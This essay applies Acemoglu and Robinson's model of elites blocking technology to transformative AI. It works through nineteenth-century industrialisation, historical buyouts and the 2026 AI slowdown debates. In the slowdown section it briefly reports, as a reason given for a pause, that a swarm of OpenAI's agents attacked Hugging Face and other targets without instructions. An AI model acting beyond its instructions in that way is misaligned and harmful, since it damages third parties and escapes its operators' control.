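Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that adopting a new technology never increases a ruler's incumbency advantage (γ is at least 1). That might be true of railways, but a government with automated police and soldiers could be much harder to remove than one that depends on people for those jobs. Such a government would have little reason to block AI, but also less reason to share the gains.

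The most important assumption is that rulers care only about expected income. Such a ruler would give up a secure billion dollars for a 1% chance of a trillion, which few people with a billion dollars would do.

### Diminishing returns cut both ways

Diminishing returns to wealth were the main reason to expect elites to settle for a share of a much larger economy. But diminishing returns also make elites more afraid of losing what they have. The following arithmetic illustrates this and isn't part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

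Suppose an elite is completely secure today. If transformative AI goes ahead, the elite's wealth will be multiplied by 1,000 if it keeps its place and divided by 1,000 if it loses it. The highest risk it would accept depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth declines as the elite gets richer.

If the elite values each extra dollar equally, it would accept about a 99.9% risk of its wealth falling by a factor of 1,000 for the chance of it rising by the same factor. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it would accept a 50% risk, because the gain would raise its utility as much as the loss would lower it. If its utility is minus one divided by its wealth, it would accept only a 0.1% risk, because the thousandfold gain would raise its utility by less than losing half its wealth would lower it.

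This last kind of elite seemed very cooperative about dividing the gains, but the same preferences make it veto an economy that would almost certainly make it 1,000 times richer.

If the economy grew a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, the logarithmic elite would accept a risk of 67% instead of 50%, but the more cautious elite would still accept only 0.1%. Both respond much more strongly to how much they would keep if they lost their position, as the next table shows for the thousandfold gain.

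| What the elite keeps if it loses its place | Highest acceptable risk: linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Minus one divided by wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of today's wealth | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 99.9% | 75% | 10% |
| Half | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| All of it | Any risk | Any risk | Any risk |

Guaranteeing the elite its present wealth removes the objection in all three cases, because it then can't end up poorer. The guarantee would take only a small share of an economy that had grown a thousandfold. But the elite has to believe it will be kept, and a ruler who has lost power can't easily make his successors pay. The guarantee also replaces only wealth, so someone who values the office itself, or who expects a successor to put him on trial, would need something else.

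An elite that is already in danger has less to gain by blocking AI. Suppose it has a 30% chance of losing its place, and nearly all its wealth, even if it stops AI. With logarithmic utility, it would accept up to a 65% risk from AI, instead of 50%. With the steepest diminishing returns, it would accept about 30.1%, barely more than the risk it already faces. Such an elite would hardly care about growth and would choose whichever course was safer. A president who is likely to lose the next election anyway might therefore accept AI, even if he is terrified of losing.

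### Four countries in the nineteenth century

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory mainly with the history of industrialisation. The table shows estimates they cite of industrial output per person (Britain in 1900 = 100) alongside the length of railway track in 1850.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 | Railway track in 1850 (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 | 9,797 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 | 5,856 |
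| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 | 1,357 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 | 501 |

Landowners or monarchs dominated politics in Britain, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary when industrialisation began. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British and, later, German rulers felt secure enough to accept it, while Russian and Austro-Hungarian rulers didn't.

British landowners controlled Parliament before 1850 and did little to help the industrial revolution, but they didn't resist it. The House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906. Many had money in trade as well as land, and feudal labour had largely disappeared, so they had few old rents to defend. When the growing middle and working classes demanded the vote, the elite gave way slowly, through reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

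This is the best historical evidence that a powerful elite can tolerate a technology that eventually takes away its position. But British landowners didn't clearly lose economically at first. As Acemoglu and Robinson note, real land rents and prices rose in the first half of the century and fell only from the 1870s. So landowners had little financial reason to object for several decades, which makes their restraint less impressive.

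Acemoglu and Robinson point to the slow pace of change to explain why the aristocracy didn't foresee its eventual loss of power and block industrialisation. By making concessions gradually, the elite held on to power for at least a century after industrialisation began to affect politics. A landowner in 1820 could expect his children, and probably his grandchildren, to live as the family always had. A head of government who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years doesn't have that reassurance.

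German elites resisted industrialisation at first but became more accepting of it from the middle of the nineteenth century. Before 1848, the Junkers, Prussia's landed aristocracy, opposed factories in the east because they feared that industrial workers would become socialists. The Prussian state was also suspicious of railways at first. From the 1850s, an alliance of landowners and industrialists, known as the coalition of iron and rye, kept the Junkers powerful. Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in the upper house of the new German Empire, where its conservative elite could essentially block laws it disliked. After the 1870s, the Junkers used their influence to get tariffs on imported food, which protected them from the worst effects of industrialisation.

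The tariffs are a good example of a politically strong group getting compensation for its economic losses instead of blocking new technology. The timing also fits, since German industry grew much faster after 1860 than before. However, Germany already had more than four times as much railway track as the Habsburg Empire in 1850, when the coalition was only beginning to form, so Junker hostility evidently hadn't stopped the railways.

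How little the Junkers had to lose is also debatable. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 article contrasts Prussia, which freed its serfs early in the nineteenth century, with the almost unreformed feudal systems of Russia and Austria-Hungary. But their later article cites the historian Clive Trebilcock, who found that most small peasants in eastern Prussia were not freed until the 1850s and 1860s. Prussia was still ahead of Russia, but by less than the date of the legal reform suggests.

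Russia is the clearest case of blocking. Under Nicholas I (1825–1855), the country built only one railway line. Officials worried that factories would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would help them move around. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Nicholas's finance minister rejected railway plans because they would encourage "frequent and useless travel". The tsar and the landowners also drew large incomes from serfdom, and a revolution could easily take their land.

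Military defeat in the Crimean War persuaded the next tsar, Alexander II, to free the serfs and build railways. The old fears turned out to be reasonable, because industrialisation created a class of urban workers who went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and helped make the revolution of 1905. A tsar who cared only about keeping the throne might well have been right to block industrialisation. The Russian case also gives direct evidence of motive, which is often missing when a government delays a technology.

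In Austria-Hungary, the emperor Francis I refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The empire got its first line only after he died in 1835, and his successors largely kept his policy until the revolutions of 1848. Acemoglu and Robinson say the consensus among historians is that state opposition explains the empire's slow growth.

Some of their own figures fit this account poorly. The empire had 1,357 kilometres of track by 1850, almost three times as much as Russia. Builders could hardly have laid most of that in the two years after the revolution, so the government must have tolerated a good deal of construction before then. Estimates of income per person in Austria alone track those for France almost exactly from 1820 to 1913. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this greatly overstates the empire's prosperity, because Austria was its richest part, but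 the emperor's hostility evidently didn't keep that part poor.

### How well the history fits

Countries can also fall behind without frightened rulers. In 1913, Italy's industrial output per person was 26 and Spain's was 22 on the same scale, close to the figures for Austria-Hungary and Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson list Spain among the laggards but don't describe rulers blocking new technology in either Italy or Spain. Coal, geography, education and foreign trade could all have affected how fast countries industrialised, and comparing four countries can't separate these influences from the fears of their rulers.

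A harder problem is that both very secure and very insecure rulers adopt technology in the model, so almost any outcome can fit unless someone measures a ruler's security independently of his technology policy. For example, Austria-Hungary began to promote industry after the revolutions of 1848, and greater political competition could explain the change. If the emperor had banned factories instead, fear of losing power could have explained that equally well. Acemoglu and Robinson's working paper also notes that Germany experienced the revolutions as intensely as Austria-Hungary did, so it isn't obvious why the German elite should count as more secure in the following decade.

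The working paper uses the United States as a case of intense political competition. Just before independence, between 50% and 80% of white adult men in the American colonies could vote, compared with 10% to 15% in Britain. Politicians who needed these votes supported railways and industry. They also had less to lose than a European monarch, because the constitution limited how much they could profit from office. The American case fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether competition or these low rents led politicians to support railways and industry.

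Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rulers of China and the Ottoman Empire were weaker than they looked. The two cases otherwise look like counterexamples, because these rulers seemed extremely secure and still resisted change. Rivals often deposed or beheaded Ottoman sultans. Selim III began to reform the army, taxes and the economy in the 1790s, and soldiers, religious authorities and landholders joined forces to remove him in 1807. His removal is good evidence that a ruler can lose his throne by attempting reform. China's Manchu emperors were descended from foreign conquerors and faced a constant threat of unrest, but Acemoglu and Robinson admit that they know less about China. They left both cases out of the detailed histories in the published article.

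They call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and ask for statistical tests. Their more modest claim is that fear of losing power influenced nineteenth-century industrialisation. The Russian and Austrian statements support that claim but don't establish how much of the gap between countries this fear explains.

### A test with modern data

Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra (2013) report strong support for the predicted pattern in *Testing the political replacement effect*, which covers 102 countries between 1980 and 2005. Governments that faced very little or a great deal of political competition reformed their economies more than those in between.

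The three economists measured market reform rather than the adoption of technology, so their test is less direct than it sounds. They used an index of economic freedom that includes trade, regulation and the size of government, according to *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, an article about the study in the magazine *Reason*. The index fits the original model, in which α can stand for better institutions as well as better machines. But a government might cut tariffs and still ban a technology that threatened it.

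The researchers measured political competition on a scale from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. China fits the pattern for secure governments. Its score stayed at −7 for decades, while its economic freedom rose from 3.74 out of 10 in 1980 to 6.16 in 2010. Reason cites Algeria, which scored +2, as an example of an insecure government that resisted reform. Its economic freedom rose only from 3.82 to 4.88.

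However, autocracy scores don't measure how secure a ruler is. A dictator who will die in office and one who will fall to a coup next month can have the same score. The period also includes the collapse of communism in Europe, when countries such as the Czech Republic introduced elections and markets at about the same time. Some of the link between competition and reform may come from that shared history rather than from rulers calculating how to stay in power.

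Other parts of the theory had mixed results. More corrupt governments reformed less, as expected if they had larger rents to protect, and governments facing a higher risk of international violence reformed more. High levels of education were not strongly linked to reform, although Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts a link.

Market reform also usually comes in pieces, and a government that starts to lose control can often reverse it, for example by closing a stock exchange or bringing back a state monopoly. This makes the first step less frightening than accepting the whole change at once. Rulers could probably stop AI at an early stage too, but if they waited until machines ran the economy and the army, they might no longer be able to.

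## Divided elites and the power to stop AI

In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, one ruler decides whether a country adopts a technology. Nobody has that much control over AI. People who want to stop it have to overcome its owners, and a government that stops it at home may still face a foreign rival that keeps developing it.

### Old wealth and new wealth

Owners of AI companies have a reason to oppose blocking transformative AI. People whose money is in office buildings or law firms may not have one, because their assets could lose most of their value once machines do the office work.

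The industrial revolution gives these older owners reason to worry. Landowners began it with most of Europe's capital and control of its governments. They should have been well placed to profit, since the new railways and factories needed a great deal of investment. But most of the growth went to new firms, and within 100 to 200 years the landed aristocracy had become a minor force in the countries that industrialised.

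One explanation is that landlords knew much less about factories than about farms. A landlord could predict what a field would yield and set the rent to take nearly all the profit. He couldn't tell what a cotton mill would earn on the same field, so he charged the market price for the land and the mill owner kept the rest. Many industrialists also started with a small loan and a single mill, then paid for the next one out of profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. Investors in the 2020s who own shares in every listed company have a similar problem, because a technology company may do much of its growing before it sells shares to the public.

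Owners can fall behind like this without getting poorer. Suppose today's owners start with all the capital, and the economy doubles ten times, growing about 1,000-fold. If they lose a tenth of their share at each doubling, they finish with 35% of the total and are about 360 times richer. If they lose half their share at each doubling, they finish with 0.1% of the total, which is worth exactly what they had at the start. An owner who cares only about comfort would be happy with the first result, but one who cares about rank might object.

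Diversification solves the problem for wealth that people can sell. If a tenth of a fortune is in AI and that tenth grows tenfold, the owner breaks even if everything else becomes worthless. But owners have to diversify early, because once investors expect AI to empty office towers, nobody will pay the old price for one. Some positions, such as a licence to practise law or command of an army, can't be sold at all. Shares also rarely bring control. Someone who buys a few Anthropic shares gets a claim on its profits but almost no say in how it develops AI.

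The most determined opponents of AI are therefore likely to be people who can't exchange their position for shares, and many of them aren't very rich, unlike AI's supporters. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's demand for computing power has concentrated capital and given the technology industry a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or bending the rules that should restrain it. If AI keeps growing, the people who gain from it will have more and more money to spend against the people who lose.

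### When a rival country goes ahead

Blocking a technology may protect a ruler from his own citizens but leave him weaker against foreign armies. Acemoglu and Robinson add this danger to their model. The ruler learns that another country might invade in the next round, and he loses everything if the invasion succeeds. The more productive his country is, the more likely it is to repel the invasion.

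The invader's technology is δ times as productive as the ruler's present technology, and φ measures how serious the threat is, with zero meaning no threat. The ruler escapes invasion with probability P[1/φδ] if he blocks the new technology and P[α/φδ] if he adopts it. As before, α is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, and P keeps each probability between 0 and 1. He adopts if

αP[½+μ]P[α/φδ] ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)]P[1/φδ].

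This is the earlier condition with each side multiplied by the chance of escaping invasion. In one example, a technology raises output by 10%, the ruler has a moderate incumbency advantage (μ = 0.2) and γ is 2. With no foreign threat, adopting is worth 0.77 to him and blocking is worth 0.80, so he blocks. If φδ is 1.25, his chance of escaping invasion is 80% if he blocks and 88% if he adopts. Adopting is then worth 0.68 and blocking 0.64, so he adopts.

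The threat of invasion doesn't change every ruler's mind. If γ is 3, blocking makes the ruler completely safe at home and is worth 0.80 to him even with the threat, so he still blocks.

A 10% gain changes the odds of a war only slightly, but transformative AI could change them greatly. Suppose that in the model a rival's technology is 1,000 times as productive and φ is 1. A ruler who refuses the technology then has a 0.1% chance of escaping invasion, while one who adopts it is safe. Nuclear weapons might protect the ruler who refuses, and in the model they would do so completely if they reduced φ to 0.001 or less. Nobody knows whether they would still deter such a rival.

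The model also treats the rival's technology as fixed. If two rulers fear AI, each can safely refuse it as long as the other does too, so they could in principle block it together. Foreign rivalry forces a ruler to adopt AI only if he expects his rival to adopt it.

Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include Japan, whose elite began rapid industrialisation after European powers and the United States threatened the country. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that the shogun's government open Japan's ports. But that government fell in 1868, and its successors carried out most of the industrialisation. Foreign pressure may therefore have worked mainly by bringing new rulers to power, which wouldn't reassure a head of government deciding whether to allow transformative AI.

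A foreign threat isn't always enough to make a country industrialize quickly. China's officials also promoted modern industry after Britain defeated the country in the Opium War in 1842, but China still fell far behind Japan.

Rulers can also try to adopt only the parts of a technology that help them fight. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Clive Trebilcock, who found that in the first half of the nineteenth century the Prussian state was interested only in industries with military uses. A government could give AI to its army and keep it out of offices and courts. That would be expensive, because civilian customers pay for much of the research and computing power that military AI needs.

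### How many people would have to agree

AI is in some ways easier to stop than railways were. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Data centres are hard to hide and need permits and huge amounts of electricity. The most capable models come from very few companies, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other developers will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few governments acting together could probably halt the training of larger models for some years.

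One government acting alone could do much less. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If every American company stopped, a Chinese company could reach the same point within about a year. It might take longer if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that China would then push the frontier very far.

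The United States already restricts chip exports to China. Amodei supports these controls and also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The controls show that a government can restrict the hardware AI depends on. But they are meant to hold back a rival, which makes it easier for the United States to continue developing AI, so they aren't an example of blocking it.

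Local authorities have a weaker veto. Some American towns and counties have paused permits for data centres, usually because residents object to the noise, the water use or the effect on electricity bills. Developers can build elsewhere, so refusals would have to spread to most places with spare electricity before they delayed transformative AI. Public pressure is enough to explain most of these pauses. A desire to protect incumbents would be a better explanation if a profession threatened by AI paid for the campaigns against data centres, or if opponents also rejected quiet sites that generated their own electricity.

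### The company slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026 and asked for limits on the whole industry. A company might delay work for a few weeks because it fears an accident, hopes to gain an advantage or wants to calm the public. The following evidence would help distinguish these motives.

| Motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety | The company states in advance what would end the delay, and supports binding rules that would cost it as much as its rivals |
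| Commercial advantage | It asks for limits while it is ahead, and lobbies for weaker rules than it recommends in public |
| Public pressure | It acts after scandals or elections, and stops when attention moves on |
| Protecting an existing position | It still opposes AI after developers fix the safety problems, or opposes only the uses that threaten it |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published in July. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and other targets without instructions to do so. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments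 to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

The employees are in one respect more believable than their employers, because they have less to gain from shaping regulation. Many also hold shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. But an employee with shares in a leading company might lose little if every rival slowed down too.

By the end of November, Anthropic had unilaterally postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay, and that staff had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

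These steps carried a commercial risk. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This would have been an odd time to hold back if Anthropic had wanted only to beat its rivals. But the steps are also modest. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own. He promised to extend the training delay if safety work was going badly in January, but the company decides whether it is.

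Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leader can gain if everybody slows down together, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Coordinated pacing would appeal both to a company that sincerely worried about safety and to one that wanted to stay in front, so his call for it doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

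Caution can also be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in those practices when they heard this. He adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Practices that attract good staff may be sincere, but they are weaker evidence of sincerity than practices that only cost the company money.

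Lobbying is more revealing because it shows which rules a company is willing to live under. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. The industry drafted that bill in October, and it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Supporting it looks much more like seeking commercial advantage than promoting safety. Bullock suggests a good test of Anthropic's position, which is to write the strong bill that Amodei describes and see whether the company supports it.

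Another suspicion, voiced by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, in Freedom Bunker's article, is that large companies want rules that newcomers can't afford. According to Diario TI, Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which addresses much of the complaint. But a start-up would have to begin paying for compliance just as it caught up with the leaders.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face about two months earlier, so safety and public pressure are both plausible motives. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. It wants developers to share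 standards, because a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

The proposal would be better evidence of concern for safety if somebody could enforce it. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and that the plan doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

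A further problem is that competitors who agree to hold back their best products may be acting as a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Governments that don't want to lose

Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". In September he also promised never to "stifle" AI. The external-threat model predicts this behavior from a ruler who expects a rival to go ahead. But a president who wanted to please investors and campaign donors might say the same. A verifiable Chinese offer to stop would distinguish the two explanations, because a president who feared only China could then accept a slowdown.

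Also in September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his own use of outside evaluators. Because nobody can enforce the accord, signing it committed companies to little, whether they were worried about safety or wanted to reassure the public. How they carry out such promises is better evidence of their motives. Anthropic, for example, has let in outside evaluators, but thezvi reports that they don't have all the access Amodei promised.

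Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most direct attempt to stop advanced AI. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until federal rules are in place. Sanders has also discussed taking half the stock of large AI companies for the public, so protecting old fortunes is unlikely to be his motive. The Democrats' midterm victory makes some kind of AI law more likely, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

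Chinese state media were as hostile to Amodei's proposal as Trump was. According to Alberto, the *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reading is understandable, since Amodei supports chip controls and China would have to slow down while behind.

The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These aims fit a shared fear of accidents, but they don't include a limit on how capable AI may become, so the dialogue falls well short of the joint block that two frightened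 rulers could agree on.

### When generosity is a handicap

The competition that makes AI hard to block can also make its gains harder to share. A company that gives away part of its profits has less to invest than a rival that keeps everything. Suppose two companies start at the same size and earn 50% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its profits, while the other gives a fifth to the public and reinvests the rest. After ten years, the first is 58 times its original size and the second is 29 times.

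The owners of the second company are still far richer than when they started, and they may not mind being half the size if both companies can survive. But if nearly all customers choose the company with the best model, they could lose almost everything by falling behind. They might then decide to put off sharing until they have won, when nobody could make them keep a promise to share.

Some kinds of sharing avoid this handicap. If existing owners give away some of their shares, the company keeps all its capital, so a pledge like Anthropic's 5% needn't slow it down. A tax on every company in a country also gives none of them an advantage over the others, but they might build their next data centres somewhere cheaper. A government that fears a foreign rival could therefore keep taxes on AI low for the same reason it refuses to block the technology. Countries could agree on a common minimum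 tax, but each would have to trust the others to collect it.

Competition can occasionally make companies more generous instead. If skilled researchers prefer to work for a company that shares its gains, its rivals may have to share more to attract them. Amodei describes a similar effect with safety practices. But this pressure will last only as long as companies need human researchers.

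## What it costs to buy consent

A researcher who can leave for a rival has bargaining power, and so does any elite that can obstruct transformative AI. Paying such an elite may be cheaper than fighting it. This reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase. *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State* illustrates it with a factory whose smoke dirties a housewife's laundry. Suppose the smoke costs her $500 a year and polluting saves the factory $200. If she paid the factory any amount between those two sums to stop, both would be better off.

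### The range of possible deals

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which an elite gets 20 and everyone else gets 80. A new technology would raise output to 1,000 but leave the elite with only 5. If the elite can veto the technology, it can keep its 20 by refusing, so it will accept any payment above 15. Everyone else would have 995 before paying the elite, compared with 80 under a veto, so they would gain from any payment below 915.

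| Payment to the elite | Elite's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 995 |
| 15 (makes the elite whole) | 20 | 980 |
| 195 (keeps the elite's share at 20%) | 200 | 800 |
| 465 (divides the surplus equally) | 470 | 530 |
| 915 (the most that others would pay) | 920 | 80 |

So a deal is possible, but it needn't be fair. In the last row, output has grown tenfold and most people have the same income as before. Even the equal division raises the elite's share of all income from 20% to 47%, because it gives each side 450 more than it has today.

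A veto is worth less if it is less likely to work. If an attempt to block the technology had a 50% chance of success, an elite that cared only about average income would expect 12.5 from trying, so it would accept a payment of 7.5 not to try. Everyone else would expect 537.5 if the attempt went ahead, so they would pay at most 457.5 to prevent it.

Many groups can only delay a technology. If the elite in the example could hold out for one year, its consent would be worth 15 to itself and up to 915 to everyone else, once rather than every year. If a bar association could keep AI out of the courts for only three years, it would be a mistake to pay its members for life, as if they could keep it out forever.

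### Who pays whom

The elite may also have to pay the public. Suppose the elite owns the machines and would receive 990 of the 1,000 units, while everyone else's total would fall from 80 to 10. If the public could stop the technology through votes or strikes, the owners would have to offer people at least 70 units to accept it, but otherwise they wouldn't have to offer anything.

A profession gives up its power to obstruct when the public pays it to stop blocking AI. If owners instead pay the public to accept their ownership, the public may be giving up power, and it then depends on the owners to keep paying. The company shares that Anthropic and others have offered are closer to the second kind of payment. Both kinds can happen together, with AI companies paying for public acceptance while a government uses some of the money to compensate lawyers.

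Consent means less when one side can threaten the other. People who accept an allowance from a government with robot police may be afraid to refuse it. An elite with an army might be able to make everyone else poorer than they are today. If it could credibly threaten to cut their income from 80 to 40, they would pay up to 955 for its consent, even though the technology was no more valuable. *Appropriation, violent enforcement, and transaction costs* (Vahabi, 2010) argues that voluntary exchange can't capture how coercive power works, so the political Coase theorem is a poor foundation for political theory.

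### Slave owners and samurai

Several historical buyouts are large enough to compare with this calculation. Somebody paid in all of these buyouts, so they can't show how often elites refused an offer or never received one.

Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire on 28 August 1833. It granted slave owners £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the money as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. The government borrowed £15 million from a group of London financiers and created government stock for the remaining £5 million. The total came to about £25 for each of the more than 800,000 people to be freed.

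The owners received labour as well as money. Only children under six became free immediately. Adults had to work for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", for up to six years, although the system ended early, in August 1838. The formerly enslaved received no compensation. *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans*, an article published by AAIHS, a society of historians, argues that they provided another £27 million through their unpaid labour as apprentices. By that figure, they contributed more to the owners' compensation than the Treasury did.

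The buyout worked in that slavery ended and the owners took the money. The legislatures of Barbados and the Virgin Islands delayed ratifying the act, so owners there were paid later. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million that the government paid in stock and found that the recipients and their agents had sold almost all of it by 1844. They think the owners needed cash.

Compensating an elite for AI would be easier than compensating Britain's slave owners in one respect, because AI would create the surplus that pays for the buyout. Abolition didn't multiply Britain's output, so the government had to borrow the £20 million. But it would be harder to work out what each person stood to lose. Officials had already registered enslaved people by name, whereas no register exists of what each banker, landlord or minister would lose to AI.

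Japan's government was in a stronger position when it bought out the samurai, the hereditary warriors who had run the country until 1868. They numbered about 1.8 million people, or 400,000 families, according to *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period*. The state still owed them yearly stipends, which took a quarter to a third of its spending in the 1870s. It first offered to convert the stipends, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made conversion compulsory and gave the rest 174 million yen in bonds. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* puts the total, including the earlier conversions, at 210 million yen, or nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876.

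The terms were much harsher for rich samurai than for poor ones. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, reports that the bonds were worth five to 14 times a year's stipend and paid 5% to 7% interest. A bond worth five times the stipend at 5% would pay a quarter of the old income, while one worth 14 times at 7% would pay 98% of it. These figures fit Basco and Tang's account, in which the richest samurai lost 75% of their income and the poorest kept nearly all of it.

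Riots followed almost at once, and in 1877 dissatisfied samurai launched a failed rebellion. More generous bonds might not have satisfied people who were angry about their lost rank. The government had also formed a conscript army in 1873, which took away the samurai's profession, and in 1876 it banned them from carrying swords.

The conversion saved the government money. Basco and Tang report that its yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million. Many samurai also took part in the new economy. The number of national banks rose from six to 153 in three years, and former samurai provided 76% of their capital. In regions with railways, the bonds shifted activity from farming into services, but Basco and Tang find little effect on long-run growth overall.

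The samurai couldn't veto the conversion, which is probably why the government could offer many of them less than they were losing. A government might treat a profession displaced by AI the same way. It would have more trouble doing this to the owners of AI companies if its army depended on their systems. The samurai could also become bankers, officials or officers, but people displaced by AI that does every job would have to rely much more on the payment.

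### Tobacco quotas and Chinese steel

The American tobacco buyout is a closer match for the professions. From 1938, a federal programme limited how much tobacco could be sold and kept the price high. A quota was in effect a licence to sell a certain weight of leaf. Capehart (2005) explains in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* why the system was failing by the early 2000s. High prices drove buyers to foreign tobacco, and the government responded to falling demand by cutting the quotas. Each year, quota owners therefore had less to lose by giving up their quotas, which gave them a good reason to settle.

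Congress ended the tobacco quota programme in October 2004. Quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota their farms had carried in 2002, and active growers received $3 a pound, both in ten annual instalments. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005) estimates the cost at about $9.6 billion. The roughly 416,000 owners received around $16,000 each on average, and some 359,000 of them were landlords who didn't grow tobacco. The roughly 57,000 growers received about $51,000 each for growing, and most also owned some quota.

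Tobacco companies paid for the buyout through a levy worth about five cents a pack. In return, the law cancelled about $2.6 billion they still owed under an earlier agreement with tobacco-growing states. Philip Morris and some public health campaigners had also supported the buyout, and wanted federal regulation of tobacco as part of the same deal. Congress passed the payments but dropped the regulation, so the campaigners who had helped build the coalition got nothing they had asked for.

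Some losers were also left out. Growers in Maryland and Pennsylvania had chosen to leave the federal programme many years earlier, so those states received no quota payments. But they still lost the money that cigarette companies had owed them, about $16 million for Maryland and $11 million for Pennsylvania.

*The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) found that many farms stopped growing tobacco after the buyout, with small farms the most likely to leave, and that production grew more efficient and exports recovered. The buyout therefore allowed the industry to change without protecting every job in it.

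A government could buy out licences to practise law or medicine in the same way, paying each holder according to earnings in some past year. But tobacco growers still had a crop to sell and could compete at the lower price, while a lawyer might find that nobody wanted to buy human legal work at any price. The model is also of little use for buying a president's consent, because a president's power has no measurable unit on which to base a payment.

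China carried out a kind of buyout without paying anyone cash. When it began to free prices, it kept planned deliveries at the old prices and let people trade anything beyond them on the market. Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Reform without Losers* that this "dual-track" approach was a hidden transfer to people who would otherwise have lost from reform.

For example, suppose the plan gave a factory 100 tonnes of steel a month at 500 yuan a tonne, while the market price was 800. Freeing all prices at once would cost the factory 30,000 yuan a month. Under the dual-track approach, it still bought its 100 tonnes at 500 yuan and paid 800 only for extra steel. The steel mill still had to deliver those 100 tonnes at 500 yuan but could sell any additional output for 800, so neither was worse off than before. Because the transfer from the mill to the factory stayed at 30,000 yuan a month whether or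 not they expanded, both would use the market price when deciding whether to do so.

This depended on a capable state. *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, by the same three economists, says that the original plan had to be feasible and that the government had to keep enforcing it. If the mill could ignore its planned deliveries and sell all its output at 800 yuan, the factory would end up worse off.

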